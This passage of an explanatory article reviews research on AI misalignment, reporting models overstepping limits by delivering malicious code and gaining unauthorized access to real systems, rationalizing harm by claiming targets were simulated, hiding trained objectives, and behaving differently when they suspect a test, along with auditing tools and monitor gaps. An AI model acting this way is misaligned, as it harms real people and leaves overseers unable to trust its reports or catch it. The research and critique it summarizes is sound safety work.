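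Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

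All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. This pattern is the main evidence that the reasoning was motivated, but it could have another cause. The maintainer was a real person, so most bad arguments that misled anyone would have favored simulation, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easy to overlook. A stronger test would use a task that is easier to complete if the target is real, and check whether the errors then favor that conclusion. The comparison between models is better evidence, since Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company.

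If the diagnosis is right, it also weakens the usual method of separating beliefs from goals, which assumes that an agent forms its beliefs before weighing the stakes. An agent whose goals influence its beliefs could find a reason to dismiss every new fact, and to an observer it would behave the same as an agent that accepted the facts and didn't care.

Not every attack came with such a justification. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the remaining runs, there is no sign in the written reasoning that the model considered such harm.

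### Do other models behave the same way?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays on ten models, and the attack continued in 42% of all runs, including those in which a model only prepared for an attack. Of the seven models they compared most closely, six often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

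Every replay also began at a point where Mythos 5 had already planned the attack and taken some steps toward it. A model might continue a plan it finds in its notes even if it would be unlikely to form such a plan itself. The institute therefore built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The exercises also began with notes, but these described earlier failed attempts at the exercise.

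| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
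| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show that good behavior can reveal little about a model's goal. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. We should expect GPT-5.5's rate to rise if the obstacles disappeared. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

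Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but this may be because they are less inclined to attack or because they are better at recognizing a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's high attack rate, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Still, its instructions did not permit the attacks even in a simulation.

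### Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic published its assessment of the July incident on the same day as the institute's and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better. The institute says it lacked the information to examine what changed in training. Anthropic knows much more about those changes, but it also has a commercial interest in the more favorable explanation.

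Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides separate evidence from four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Their mistaken belief that they were in a simulation was therefore much more excusable than in the July case. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make clear that the situation was not a simulation, the model still went ahead. The models kept trying to complete the exercise throughout the incidents, which again suggests that we should attribute to them the goal of finishing the task.

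Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to do anything similar, so the tiny rate may be misleading. A first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and even in those the model may have had no reason to leave its task.

### Searching for a hidden objective

None of these experiments looked for a state that represents a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have an objective they had chosen, then tested whether investigators could find such a state in it. They based the objective on *reward models*, which score responses during training in place of human raters. They invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language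 model on documents describing them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these quirks and trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

The finished model also exploited the other five quirks, which nobody had rewarded it for exploiting. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. The model could read about a quirk and act on it, so its behavior drew on a common store of information about what reward models like. An experimenter could in principle change its behavior by changing that information.

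Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

| What investigators used | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Odd habits, and with unusual prompts, some of what the model knew about reward models |
| Training data | Documents describing the quirks |
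| Activations | Features related to reward models, active where the conversation gave no reason for them |

One of the unusual prompts had the model write the user's side of a conversation. Training had discouraged confessions on the assistant's side, so the model disclosed more when it wrote as the user. Behavior could therefore reveal part of the objective to someone who knew to try such prompts.

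The teams' results differed sharply, but four teams are too few to rule out a difference in skill. The successful teams also had two advantages at once. Reading the training documents reveals a model's history rather than its internal states, and here the documents nearly gave away the answer. If a model acquired an unwanted goal by accident, no document would describe it so directly.

### Audits without the training data

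In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description preserved more of the information in the activation. The researchers gave this tool to AI agents assigned to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

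The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle come to use a private code in which "a formal letter" meant something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. As in the earlier audit, the researchers had deliberately misaligned the model, so success was easy to score but may not carry over to goals that arise by accident.

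They also used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. In the hacking exercises, the institute counted how often models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, so the count will miss any suspicion that a model did not write there.

Anthropic now reports a measure of this kind for new models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines audit transcripts, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

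cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. The complaint is fair, because the direction of the effect could vary. In the institute's tests, models that suspected an alignment test generally held back, while Mythos 5 used the idea that its target was simulated to justify going ahead. A safety score could therefore be too favorable or too harsh, and the percentage alone doesn't indicate which. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the same audits again.

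### From experiments to a claim of low risk

Anthropic combined such evidence to conclude that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Its *Risk Report* (2026) treats several possibilities separately. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe hidden misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere, and it expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The July incident seems closer to the second kind, since Mythos 5 gave good answers to direct questions but behaved badly during a long, difficult task.

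Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its current models have hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It calls hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

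How much a second line of evidence adds to the first depends on whether both could fail for the same reason. Suppose two tests each detect a hidden goal 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they always fail together, because the model recognizes both as tests, both will miss it 20% of the time and the second test adds nothing. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

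METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

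The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's September assessment of the four other incidents also suggests weaknesses in its monitoring. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

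In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the difficulty goes beyond one company's report. Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. The coin agent's perfect training record had the same limitation, but for these systems nobody yet knows all the situations that might reveal a different goal. METR's main reason for accepting the low estimate, that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, doesn't depend on what the model's goals are. But that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.
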